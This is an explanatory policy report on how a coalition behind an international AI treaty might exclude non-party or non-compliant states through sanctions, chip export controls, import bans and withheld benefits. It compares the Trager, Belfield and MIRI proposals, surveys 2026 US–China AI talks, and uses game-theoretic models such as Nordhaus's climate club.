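# Excluding non-compliant countries from AI trade and benefits: design options and precedents

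## Countries outside an AI agreement and the tools used against them

Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed international agreements under which governments would limit or temporarily halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Such a treaty would bind only the states that join, called parties, which together form a coalition. States that have not joined are non-parties. Exclusion means withholding trade, technology or benefits from a state because it has not joined the agreement or has broken it. Governments have used exclusion for decades to police nuclear technology, ozone-depleting chemicals and banking. No AI agreement with an exclusion rule appears to have been in force in early December 2026, so the evidence on how such a rule would work comes from those older regimes, from US restrictions on the sale of AI chips, and from theory.

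*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, gives the usual reasons for seeking an international agreement instead of relying on domestic regulation. The hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation. Harm from AI can cross borders. States that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up.

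Most of the proposals would limit compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes from specialised AI chips, thousands of which are housed together in data centres. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations, and a proposal typically sets a number of FLOP above which a training run needs oversight or is banned. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, although this is an observed pattern that could weaken. Compute also suits exclusion because officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which they cannot do with ideas. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collect start at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If kept busy 40% of the time, one chip would reach 10^21 FLOP in about a month,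 while a thousand would take more than nine months to reach 10^25. A coalition that chose the low threshold would therefore have to keep outsiders from owning almost any AI chips. With the high threshold, it could ignore small stocks, at least until better algorithms let developers get the same results with less compute.

### How outsiders can undo an agreement

A state free-rides when it benefits from the safety an agreement produces without sharing the burdens. If the leading AI powers stopped training larger models, every other country would benefit from the lower risk, whether or not it had signed. A free-rider with no AI industry does little harm beyond failing to contribute. A state does more harm if it uses the others' restraint to get ahead, or sells people a place to operate outside the rules.

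The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has drafted an agreement to do this and describes many ways in which countries outside it (non-parties) could wreck it. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful moving to a non-party would help its AI programme disproportionately. Member governments could also secretly send banned research abroad, and the suspicion that they were doing so would weaken trust among members. Firms in non-parties avoid the cost of safety work and inspections and can undercut firms that bear it, which gives the firms that lose business a motive to lobby their governments against joining. Even a harmless non-party costs money to monitor. That cost is highest at the start, when there are many states to monitor and few to share the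 work, and MIRI expects it to deter small countries most.

How much any one outsider matters depends on the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI believes that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, so in its view one reckless project anywhere could defeat the agreement, however careful the parties are. If the worry is AI-assisted hacking or fraud, an agreement that covers most developers prevents much of the harm, and a few holdouts are tolerable. People who disagree about how hard to press outsiders often do so because they have different dangers in mind.

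A government that leads in AI would worry most about a non-party catching up. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) describes a non-party that starts far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build the data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months. Finke therefore recommends that parties be able to withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could restart their own programmes before the non-party catches up. However, a short notice period leaves every party less sure that the others will stay in the agreement.

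Finke also suggests that if an outsider catches up, this might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties accepts in narrow cases as a ground for leaving a treaty. The argument looks weak for a carefully drafted agreement, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and drafters who write a rule about outsiders have foreseen it. It is more plausible politically, since a government that sees a rival overtaking it will probably find some reason to leave.

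### Three kinds of outsider

An outsider is any state to which exclusion might apply, and outsiders differ enough that one rule will not fit them all.

The clearest case is a country that never joined the agreement and ignores its rules. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. The AI equivalent would be a government that declines to sign and invites developers to its territory to train models above the limit. Such a government would be harder to accuse because it had broken no promise, but it would be doing what the coalition wants to stop.

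Other non-parties follow the rules without joining. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but its declared policy since 1983 has been to respect the convention's rules on navigation. A country might similarly ban large AI training runs under its own law but refuse to admit foreign inspectors or pay dues. Excluding such a country would penalise the behaviour the coalition wants to encourage. If the coalition does not exclude it, the country has less reason to join, and the coalition has to judge its compliance without any right to inspect.

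Another category is the party in breach, such as North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985, came into conflict with international inspectors in the early 1990s and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The coalition has its strongest legal case against a party in breach, because the state agreed to the rule it broke, but someone has to establish the facts first. Whether a state belongs in this category can also be disputed. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, so some consider it a party in breach and others a non-party. If an exclusion rule treated the two categories differently, this dispute would affect which measures applied.

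### Four tools

News reports often use "sanctions" for every kind of economic pressure. The table distinguishes four tools by whom they bind and what triggers them.

| Tool | Who has to obey | What sets it off | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions: economic penalties meant to change, limit or condemn conduct | Banks, traders and others under the sanctioning state's law | A decision about what the target has done | Freezing the foreign assets of a laboratory that trains above the limit |
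| Export control: a legal requirement of permission before listed items may go abroad | Exporters | The item, its destination, its buyer or its intended use | Requiring a licence for each shipment of AI chips |
| Import ban: a prohibition on buying from an outsider | Importers and customers inside the coalition | Where the product comes from | Blocking AI services that non-parties sell |
| Withheld benefit: something the coalition supplies to members only | Nobody outside the coalition | Lack of membership | Refusing access to shared computing clusters |

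Sanctions can reach further than the other tools, restricting shipping, finance and travel unrelated to the offence. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Without such an order, each government acts under its own law and the target looks for gaps between them. An export control is narrower. A government can impose one without accusing the target of anything, and can still approve applications for licences. The United States bars China from the most advanced AI chips but, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence. In practice, the two tools overlap. The US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with listed goods without a licence, is legally an export control but feels much like a sanction to the firms on it.

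Export controls were developed around goods that cross borders, but companies can use chips in another country without importing them. Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips rented time on them in South-East Asian data centres, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report of 1 December 2026. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such remote access on 16 November. Import bans have a similar weakness, because customers may reach foreign AI services over the internet, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. A ban would still affect companies that buy openly and have lawyers, which make up a large part of the market.

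Withholding benefits is the easiest tool to administer, because the coalition only has to decline to supply something. Its strength depends on how valuable the benefit is, and it has no effect on a state that does not want the benefit.

### Four purposes

A coalition can exclude a state for different reasons. One is coercion, which means imposing or threatening a penalty to make the state change its policy. Another is denial, which means keeping the state from getting the means to do something, whether or not its policy changes. The coalition may only want to protect its own firms from being undercut, so that they do not turn against the agreement. Or it may want to make membership attractive by reserving benefits for members.

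The same result can count as a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Suppose a coalition cuts off chips to a government that keeps trying to build a frontier model but lacks the hardware to succeed. The measure has failed as coercion, because the government is still trying, but it has worked as denial. If the government makes adequate chips of its own, denial fails too, and the threat to withhold chips loses its force. An import ban on that country's AI services could still protect members' firms in their home markets, but not in third countries.

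Governments have an interest in blurring these terms. WPXI reports that Beijing called the November rule on remote access "economic coercion". By the definitions above, the rule looks more like denial, because it keeps computing power from Chinese developers and does not depend on Beijing changing its policy. As denial, it succeeds if Chinese developers end up with less compute, or get it later, than they would have without the rule. That is harder to measure than whether China gave way, which would be the test for coercion, because nobody observes what would have happened without the rule.

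MIRI offers North Korea as a good historical example of how to deal with a state that pursues dangerous technology against worldwide norms, but the example is much less encouraging when each purpose is considered separately. Denial failed, since North Korea built nuclear weapons, and the severe sanctions that followed have not made it give them up. The sanctions may have deterred other governments from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea's own record is not evidence of that. MIRI's other example, Iran, relies on repeated sabotage of the country's nuclear programme. Sabotage is denial by force, so it provides little evidence of what withholding trade can achieve.

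Sales and prices inside the coalition's market are the evidence for whether a tool protects that market. Whether it attracts members depends on how many states joined that would otherwise have stayed out. The total number of members is not enough to establish this, because some states would have signed anyway.

The purposes also conflict when someone has to write the rule. A coercive measure works best if the target believes it will end on compliance, whereas denial has to last as long as the capability would be dangerous. Attracting members requires a benefit, and if that benefit is advanced chips, the coalition gives each new member some of the hardware it is trying to control. MIRI proposes offering access to supervised computing clusters instead, where the coalition can see what members do with the chips.

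### US–China talks in late 2026

Such proposals generally need both the United States and China. MIRI calls the two countries "key players", and Finke assumes an agreement that China and the NATO members have signed. So far, the US and Chinese governments have only set up a channel for talks.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they announced that they would hold another round in November and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Neither step limits what anyone may build. President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up its AI work to China, according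 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His reason was the US lead over China, which he put at a year or more. Finke, using a published estimate, puts it at about seven months.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

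The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), but this is an Epoch Times article and weak evidence for so large a claim. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that he had also vowed at the summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

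The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet udn. It is unclear whether it took place, and the Associated Press's 1 December account of US-China relations does not mention it. That account reports that the United States warned American companies that China may penalise them for obeying US sanctions and export controls. For now, the United States is using exclusion against the country that an AI agreement would most need as a founding member, and firms that trade with both countries risk penalties from each.

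## What proposed AI agreements would do about outsiders

The United States currently restricts chip sales to China regardless of what safety rules China adopts. Under proposed international agreements, a country could instead gain access to trade by accepting the agreement's rules. The proposals differ on how much a coalition should withhold from outsiders and who should decide, but they differ most on whether China would help run the system or be its main target.

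### Certificates for whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge how well each country regulates its AI companies. It would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies or models, much as existing bodies assess countries' aviation safety or their controls on money laundering. A country would qualify if it had written the international standards into its law and could show it was able to enforce them.

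In one version of the proposal, a government would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. National regulators would deal directly with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have less chance to learn a leading laboratory's secrets. The scheme excludes AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could lose its certificate for supervising companies badly but not for what its military was building.

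Members would enforce the certificates by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified country, and by no longer exporting AI chips, models and other inputs to it. Trager and colleagues suggest that members share information about sensitive sales, as existing groups of exporting countries do, so that a buyer cannot shop around for a willing seller. They also expect that a country would need a certificate to receive exports but could still be refused, because governments already weigh other factors when they restrict AI technology. This makes the reward for joining less certain.

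The import ban could cover much more than AI products. If a carmaker in an uncertified country used a local AI model to design a part, the ban would arguably cover the finished car, and customs officers could not tell from looking at the car that AI had been used. A ban on AI services alone would be easier to apply but would threaten much less of the country's trade. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that trade controls would have to develop further to cope with it.

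The IAIO would decide who gets a certificate, so it matters a lot who controls its board. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries at the time, while giving other countries a voice, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, does for nuclear technology. But they think the great powers have less in common on AI than on nuclear power or aviation, and that some might use the IAIO's monitoring to find out what rival companies can do. They leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN body, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private organisations, and suggest a small group of countries could start it and admit others later.

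A country would be excluded because it lacks a certificate, so it could presumably end its exclusion by earning one. Some governments may be willing to regulate but lack the staff. The IAIO could monitor companies for them and leave them to punish violations, so that poor countries would not lose trade just because they could not afford a technical regulator.

### Making members enforce the restrictions

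In the basic version of this scheme, the organisation only asks its members to adopt the trade restrictions. Each member would prefer to leave the cost to others, because a member that keeps trading with a country that has lost its certificate gains business from those that stop.

Trager and colleagues therefore describe a stronger version, in which a country has to write the trade bans into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. Governments would get some lead time to do so. If a country later lost its certificate, the bans would take effect under every member's existing laws. A member that wanted to keep trading with that country would have to change its law, which would put at risk its own certificate and its access to all the other members' markets. Punishing a violator would then be the default, whereas it normally requires governments to organise themselves. The effect resembles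 that of secondary measures, which are penalties on third countries or firms that keep trading with an excluded state.

This version would take more political will to launch and could break down more suddenly. If a major market left, every remaining member would have to choose between trading with it and keeping its own certificate. Some might leave too, making certification worth less to those that stayed. According to the paper, the departure of a few key markets could reduce the agreement to its weaker version or end it.

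The stronger rule is therefore least credible against the countries that matter most. If the United States lost its certificate, the law in every other member country would require the government to ban products that contain American AI. Most governments would probably change the law first. The threat is much more believable against a small country, but a small country is less likely to be developing the most dangerous systems.

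Trager and colleagues note that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation. Shipping may be an easy case, however, because a ship has to enter a port, where officials can inspect and hold it, while AI services pass through no such checkpoint. Trager and colleagues also cite evidence that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance law are the most likely to achieve their aims, though governments may accept such provisions mainly where they already intend to comply.

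### Chips only for countries with safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes withholding only the most advanced AI chips from non-compliant countries and leaving most trade unrestricted. He models this on the nuclear regime, in which the IAEA carries out inspections and the NPT restricts exports to countries that do not accept them. An International AI Agency would set safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that show whether a country uses a technology only as permitted. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to countries that did not meet the safeguards.

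Such chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rule would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers. The agreement also needs few members, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects these countries to take part because they would not want a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by not regulating them, to undercut their companies and endanger their citizens. He argues that other countries would then join to keep their access to chips.

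An outsider might try to stockpile chips in advance. Belfield thinks this would fail because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. This is a good argument if the aim is to stop outsiders from overtaking the leaders, but it is weaker if the danger begins at some fixed level of capability, since an outsider with a large stock of old chips could still reach that level.

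Exclusion comes at the end of his plan, which has four phases:

1. The United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique ID and record its owners in a registry until someone destroys it. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip at every stage, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, its last recorded holder has to answer for it. Random checks should be enough, because anyone diverting chips for a frontier training run would need a great many of them.
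3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip could help to prove its location by answering a coded message, since a reply from farther away takes longer. A limit on connection speeds would stop buyers from joining chips into a large cluster, and a chip that needed a regularly renewed digital certificate would slow down or stop when the renewals did.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency's safeguards.

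This order would let the allies put off deciding whether they wanted an agreement, because the first three phases would also help them enforce the export controls they already have. It would be less attractive to a country already under export controls, which would see the allies build a registry and perhaps a remote off switch years before offering it any terms for access.

Belfield says that denial need not be permanent, because participating states "can reassess" a country that comes into compliance. The agency would monitor compliance, but the states that control the exports would apparently keep the final decision, so a country that complied could still be refused for other reasons.

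Belfield concedes that the agreement would give outsiders a reason to smuggle chips, find algorithms that need fewer of them, and build their own chip industries. Writing in 2024, he replies that existing export controls already have these effects, that little smuggling was taking place, and that an independent supply chain was years if not decades away. He also concedes that the agreement would create a hierarchy, as the NPT did, between countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. He says this might be resented by countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips but lack an effective system for regulating frontier AI.

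China might see the agreement as one more hostile act. Belfield thinks this would not be entirely fair, because existing export controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while the agreement would offer a way to regain access. This argument is weaker now that the United States licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. To attract China, the agreement would have to offer more than China can get by bargaining with the United States directly.

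### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, sets out 15 draft articles with commentary. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and would oversee a technical body that ran the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without making others comply, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The rules on outsiders are meant to extend that time to decades.

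MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Trager and colleagues give the same figure as an example of where licensing might begin, and Belfield treats 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A government that properly licensed a 10^25 FLOP training run could keep its IAIO certificate under Trager and colleagues' proposal but would break MIRI's agreement. A stricter rule leaves the coalition with more countries to exclude.

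Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to non-parties of AI chips and the machines that make them would face a "presumption of denial". Members would also need authorisation to sell a non-party any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including processors for phones and laptops. This requirement would give the coalition a say over a large part of a non-party's electronics industry without banning the sales, and it is far broader than Belfield's rule.

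Non-parties could still rent computing power in member countries, subject to monitoring to ensure they were not training banned models. Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could also end these rentals, and could even cut off access to AI models over the internet. Allowing both at first seems sensible, because hospitals and businesses in a non-party country could keep using AI and the coalition could still threaten to withdraw access. Withdrawing it would push those customers towards domestic suppliers and smuggled chips.

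In its follow-up post on non-parties, MIRI adds bans on importing AI services from countries outside the agreement and restrictions on the raw materials that those countries' AI industries need. The draft articles refer to trade restrictions only in general terms and don't specify an import ban.

Countries denied chips can still learn to train AI models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a country could use its old chips to train a model that would originally have taken 27 times as much computation. The chips would wear out, but perhaps not fast enough to offset these gains. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, and forbids members to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. MIRI's post says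 that researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue such work should risk arrest, while the coalition would pay for other former AI developers to move into safer research.

Members would keep the right to own AI chips, but under close supervision. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility with continuous monitoring. A training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For India or Brazil, joining would mean giving two foreign powers each a veto over medium-sized AI projects on its own territory. The paper predicts that nearly all countries will join anyway, because of the influence of the United States and China and because governments will come to understand the risks. Small countries would not have to contribute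 to the regular budget, which the members of the Executive Council would pay.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic status complicates joining. If the coalition treated it as an ordinary non-party, the presumption of denial would apply to the machines its chip factories need. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. An AI agreement would need a similar category for places that comply without joining, and other governments might then ask to use it.

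### From sanctions to force

Under MIRI's draft, a member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The draft has no procedure for expelling a member. The Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

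Members can take Protective Actions against both parties and non-parties. These require credible evidence that a country or group is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. Except in an emergency, members would first try trade restrictions or sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. The member would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action. A founder that had acted recklessly could presumably block criticism of itself there too.

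Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but non-parties would have made no such promise. If a non-party had nuclear weapons, attacking its data centres could start a war. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes deterrence more effective. They may be right about a government that expects to be left alone if it complies, but one that expects an attack in any case has little reason to reveal where its chips are.

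MIRI's scheme backs its sanctions with the threat of force. The other two schemes rely on access to markets and chips, so a country that could bear losing that access could remain non-compliant. But sanctions have less time to work in MIRI's scheme, because members who think superintelligence is close will not wait years for trade restrictions to take effect.

Under the draft, force must end when the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, when the country has verifiably given up or destroyed the relevant chips, or when the attacking state decides that the threat has passed. The draft sets no comparable conditions for ending sanctions or restoring the right to buy chips, and none of its 15 articles explains how a country joins or rejoins the agreement. This is probably an omission in an early draft, since MIRI wants the agreement to be open to everyone willing to join, but it is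 a serious gap in any measure meant to coerce.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends, and during that time hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. If this worked, no country could use its membership to build up an AI industry and then leave with it. But a government determined to race for superintelligence would probably keep its chips anyway. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and give North Korea as an example. They mention stronger options, including off switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently shut down each other's data centres.

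### The proposals compared

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Countries without an IAIO certificate | Countries that do not meet the agency's safeguards | Non-parties, with separate measures for parties in breach |
| What they lose | AI inputs and models, and the right to sell products containing their AI to members | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | AI chips and chipmaking machines, and other advanced chips unless authorised. MIRI's post adds import bans on AI services |
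| Who decides | The IAIO certifies and members enforce under national law | The agency monitors and participating states control exports | A US–Chinese Executive Council and its technical body |
| Way back in | Earn a certificate | Comply, then ask participating states to reassess | No procedure for joining or rejoining |
| China's position | Could qualify like any other country | Starts outside but could gain access by complying | Founder with a veto |

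### China as founder or target

The last row of the table shows the main disagreement. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) gives the leading role to the United States and its democratic allies, arguing that they can use their position in AI to advance global security and prosperity. His title recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations, which used the American lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses and limit the dangers. Belfield also starts from allied control of the chip supply, and in the same paper he proposes that the United States and allied democracies build frontier AI in a joint project with their companies.

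An allied coalition could begin without China's consent. Its members already cooperate on export controls and hold most of the important positions in the supply chain. However, it would be excluding the country best able to replace what it withholds. MIRI argues that no country outside a coalition of the United States, its close allies and China could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. But if China stayed outside, it could develop its own chips and eventually sell them to other outsiders.

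The choice also depends on which danger the agreement is meant to address. A coalition of allies that keeps its lead in AI can reduce the risk that hostile governments misuse the technology. But a lead does not protect against the misaligned superintelligence that MIRI fears, which a Chinese or an American laboratory could build.

Making China a founder would require major concessions from Washington. Under MIRI's draft, American companies could normally sell AI chips to China, although the largest clusters would operate under inspection. Sales of chipmaking machines, even within a single member country, would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. The United States could therefore stop China from buying the most advanced machines, but China could also stop the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, from supplying a factory in Arizona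 or Taiwan. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the US lead in AI. They think this is justified because they consider a race more dangerous. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely than they do would have good reason to disagree.

Trager and colleagues partly avoid the choice by applying one test to every country, and China could pass it. But a certificate would not guarantee exports, so the United States could continue refusing to sell chips to a certified China on military grounds. China would then have accepted international standards in return for access to markets for its AI products, which has some value but would not restore the access to chips that export controls have taken away.

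A coalition could also begin with allies and admit China later. But China would then have to accept rules written by countries that had spent years denying it chips, and the offer would lose value as its own chips improved. Scher and colleagues sketch the opposite order as one possibility. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then open secure communication channels and exchange information about their most powerful systems, and only later negotiate limits and bring in everyone else. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles an early part of this sequence. The same stage of the sequence also includes advance notice of large training runs and annual confidential disclosures about powerful systems, but the reported results of the talks so far include neither.

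## How exclusion changes the decision to join

A government considering any of these schemes would weigh the cost of following the rules against what it stood to lose by staying out. A simple inequality shows how exclusion affects this choice. A state joins if

b + p(1 − s)L ≥ c

The letters stand for the following, with c, b and L in per cent of the state's GDP:

- c is the cost of complying, minus any safety the state gains from its own restraint.
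- b is the value of the benefits that the coalition reserves for members.
- L is what the state would lose if the coalition cut it off completely.
- s is the share of that loss it could avoid by substitution, meaning that it makes the withheld goods itself or buys them elsewhere.
- p is the chance that the coalition carries out its threat.

The safety that other members produce is left out of the comparison between joining and staying out, because the state enjoys it either way, which makes free-riding tempting. The state decides based on its own estimates of what it would gain and lose, so a coalition's determination to exclude it doesn't affect its decision if it thinks the coalition is bluffing.

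A hypothetical state would lose 2% of GDP by complying and 3% if it were completely cut off. It could avoid half the cut-off loss by substitution, and it sees an 80% chance that the coalition will act. Its expected loss from staying out is 0.8 × 0.5 × 3, or 1.2% of GDP, which is less than the cost of complying, so it stays out. If members also receive a benefit worth 1% of GDP, the expected loss from staying out rises to 2.2% and the state joins. Without the benefit, even a certain threat would raise that loss to only 1.5%. At an 80% chance of action, blocking substitution would work only if the state could replace no more than about a sixth of what it lost. A coalition that offers members an attractive benefit may therefore need much less power to punish non-members.

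The inequality assumes that a state that joins is safe from being cut off. This may not be true, since under Trager and colleagues' proposal members could still refuse exports to a certified country. Suppose the invented state expects a 30% chance of losing its supplies even as a member. Joining would then lower the risk from 80% to 30%, which is worth only 0.75% of GDP. Adding the 1% benefit brings the total to 1.75%, which is too little for the state to join. Current US restrictions would give China reason to doubt that membership would protect its supplies.

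### Tipping points and minimum participation

The loss from exclusion also depends on who has already joined. Suppose each supplier in the coalition can impose a loss of 0.5% of GDP, the threat is certain, and there is no substitution or reserved benefit. A state with a compliance cost of 2% would stay out if it faced three suppliers, which could cost it 1.5%, but would join if it faced four. If that state is also a supplier, the next outsider faces five, so a state with a compliance cost of 2.5% would join too. The same agreement could therefore stall at three members or spread to nearly everyone, depending on how many suppliers join at the start.

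Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains the decision to join as a mixture of two games. Protecting a shared resource is often a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone did. Trade sanctions make the decision more like a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others are doing.

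As long as one capable supplier stays outside the coalition, an excluded state can buy from it, so the last major supplier to join might add more pressure than all the earlier ones combined.

Reaching four suppliers is also hard if they have the same compliance cost as the outsider, because each of the four faces only three others and would do better to leave. A minimum-participation clause can solve this by keeping the agreement from taking effect until enough states have joined. If the minimum is five, a government that signs early bears no cost while it waits. The fifth state cannot free-ride by refusing to sign, because the agreement would not take effect without it. It will sign if the safety that all five produce is worth more to it than 2% of GDP. After that, any member that leaves faces four suppliers and gains nothing, provided that the agreement does not lapse when one member withdraws.

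*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a treaty clause threatening trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the threat is credible. In the model's equilibrium, no country restricts trade.

Fifty signatures from countries without a chip industry would put little pressure on an outsider to join an AI agreement. A clause could instead require the signatures of the five chip suppliers on which Belfield's plan depends, but each of them could then hold up the agreement to extract concessions.

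### Nordhaus's climate club

The numbers so far are invented, but *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) used a model of the world economy to estimate how large a penalty would persuade countries to cut carbon emissions. A country with a tenth of the world's output suffers roughly a tenth of the damage from its own emissions. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of harm worldwide, that country would set its own carbon price at about $2.50. Countries can agree to do more, but in a simple model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Each new member raises the agreed price further above what the members would choose alone, so leaving becomes more tempting.

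In Nordhaus's proposed club, every member keeps its carbon price at or above an agreed level, using a tax, tradable permits or both. Members put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%, on a model with 15 countries and regions. For each combination, he used a computer to search for a stable coalition, meaning one in which no country or group of countries could do better by joining or leaving.

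With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% or 3% brought in all or nearly all regions. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. A higher carbon price makes compliance much more expensive, while the damage from a given tariff stays the same.

At medium tariff rates, requiring a carbon price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price than requiring $50, because so many countries stayed out. An AI coalition could face the same trade-off between a strict rule with few members and a milder one with many. How much the missing members mattered would depend on the danger the coalition was trying to prevent.

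Nordhaus analyzes whether the United States would join, assuming a carbon price of $25 and a club that already includes all other high-income countries.

| US gain or loss per year | If it joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% tariff | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

The tariff makes joining worth about $52 billion more to the United States, but the penalty for staying out accounts for only $15.6 billion of this. The other $36.7 billion is what the United States would gain as a member by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. A large importer can profit from a modest tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. In the inequality, most of the incentive therefore comes from b. The penalty alone would still have been enough to make joining worthwhile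 in this case, though by a much smaller margin.

A coalition that withheld chips would collect no tariff revenue and would lose sales, so one cannot conclude from Nordhaus's low tariffs that mild chip restrictions would be enough to bring countries into an AI agreement.

Nordhaus's choice of a tariff on all imports also matters. Many proposals would tax imports only according to the carbon emitted in making them, but he finds this does little to persuade countries to join. US coal-fired power stations, for example, are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. A ban on AI services from outsiders would have the same weakness against a country that uses its AI mainly at home or in its armed forces. Trager and colleagues' wider import ban would put more trade at risk.

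The countries with the highest compliance costs stayed out most often. South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 88% for Canada. The equivalent in AI would be the countries with the largest AI industries, which the coalition also needs most.

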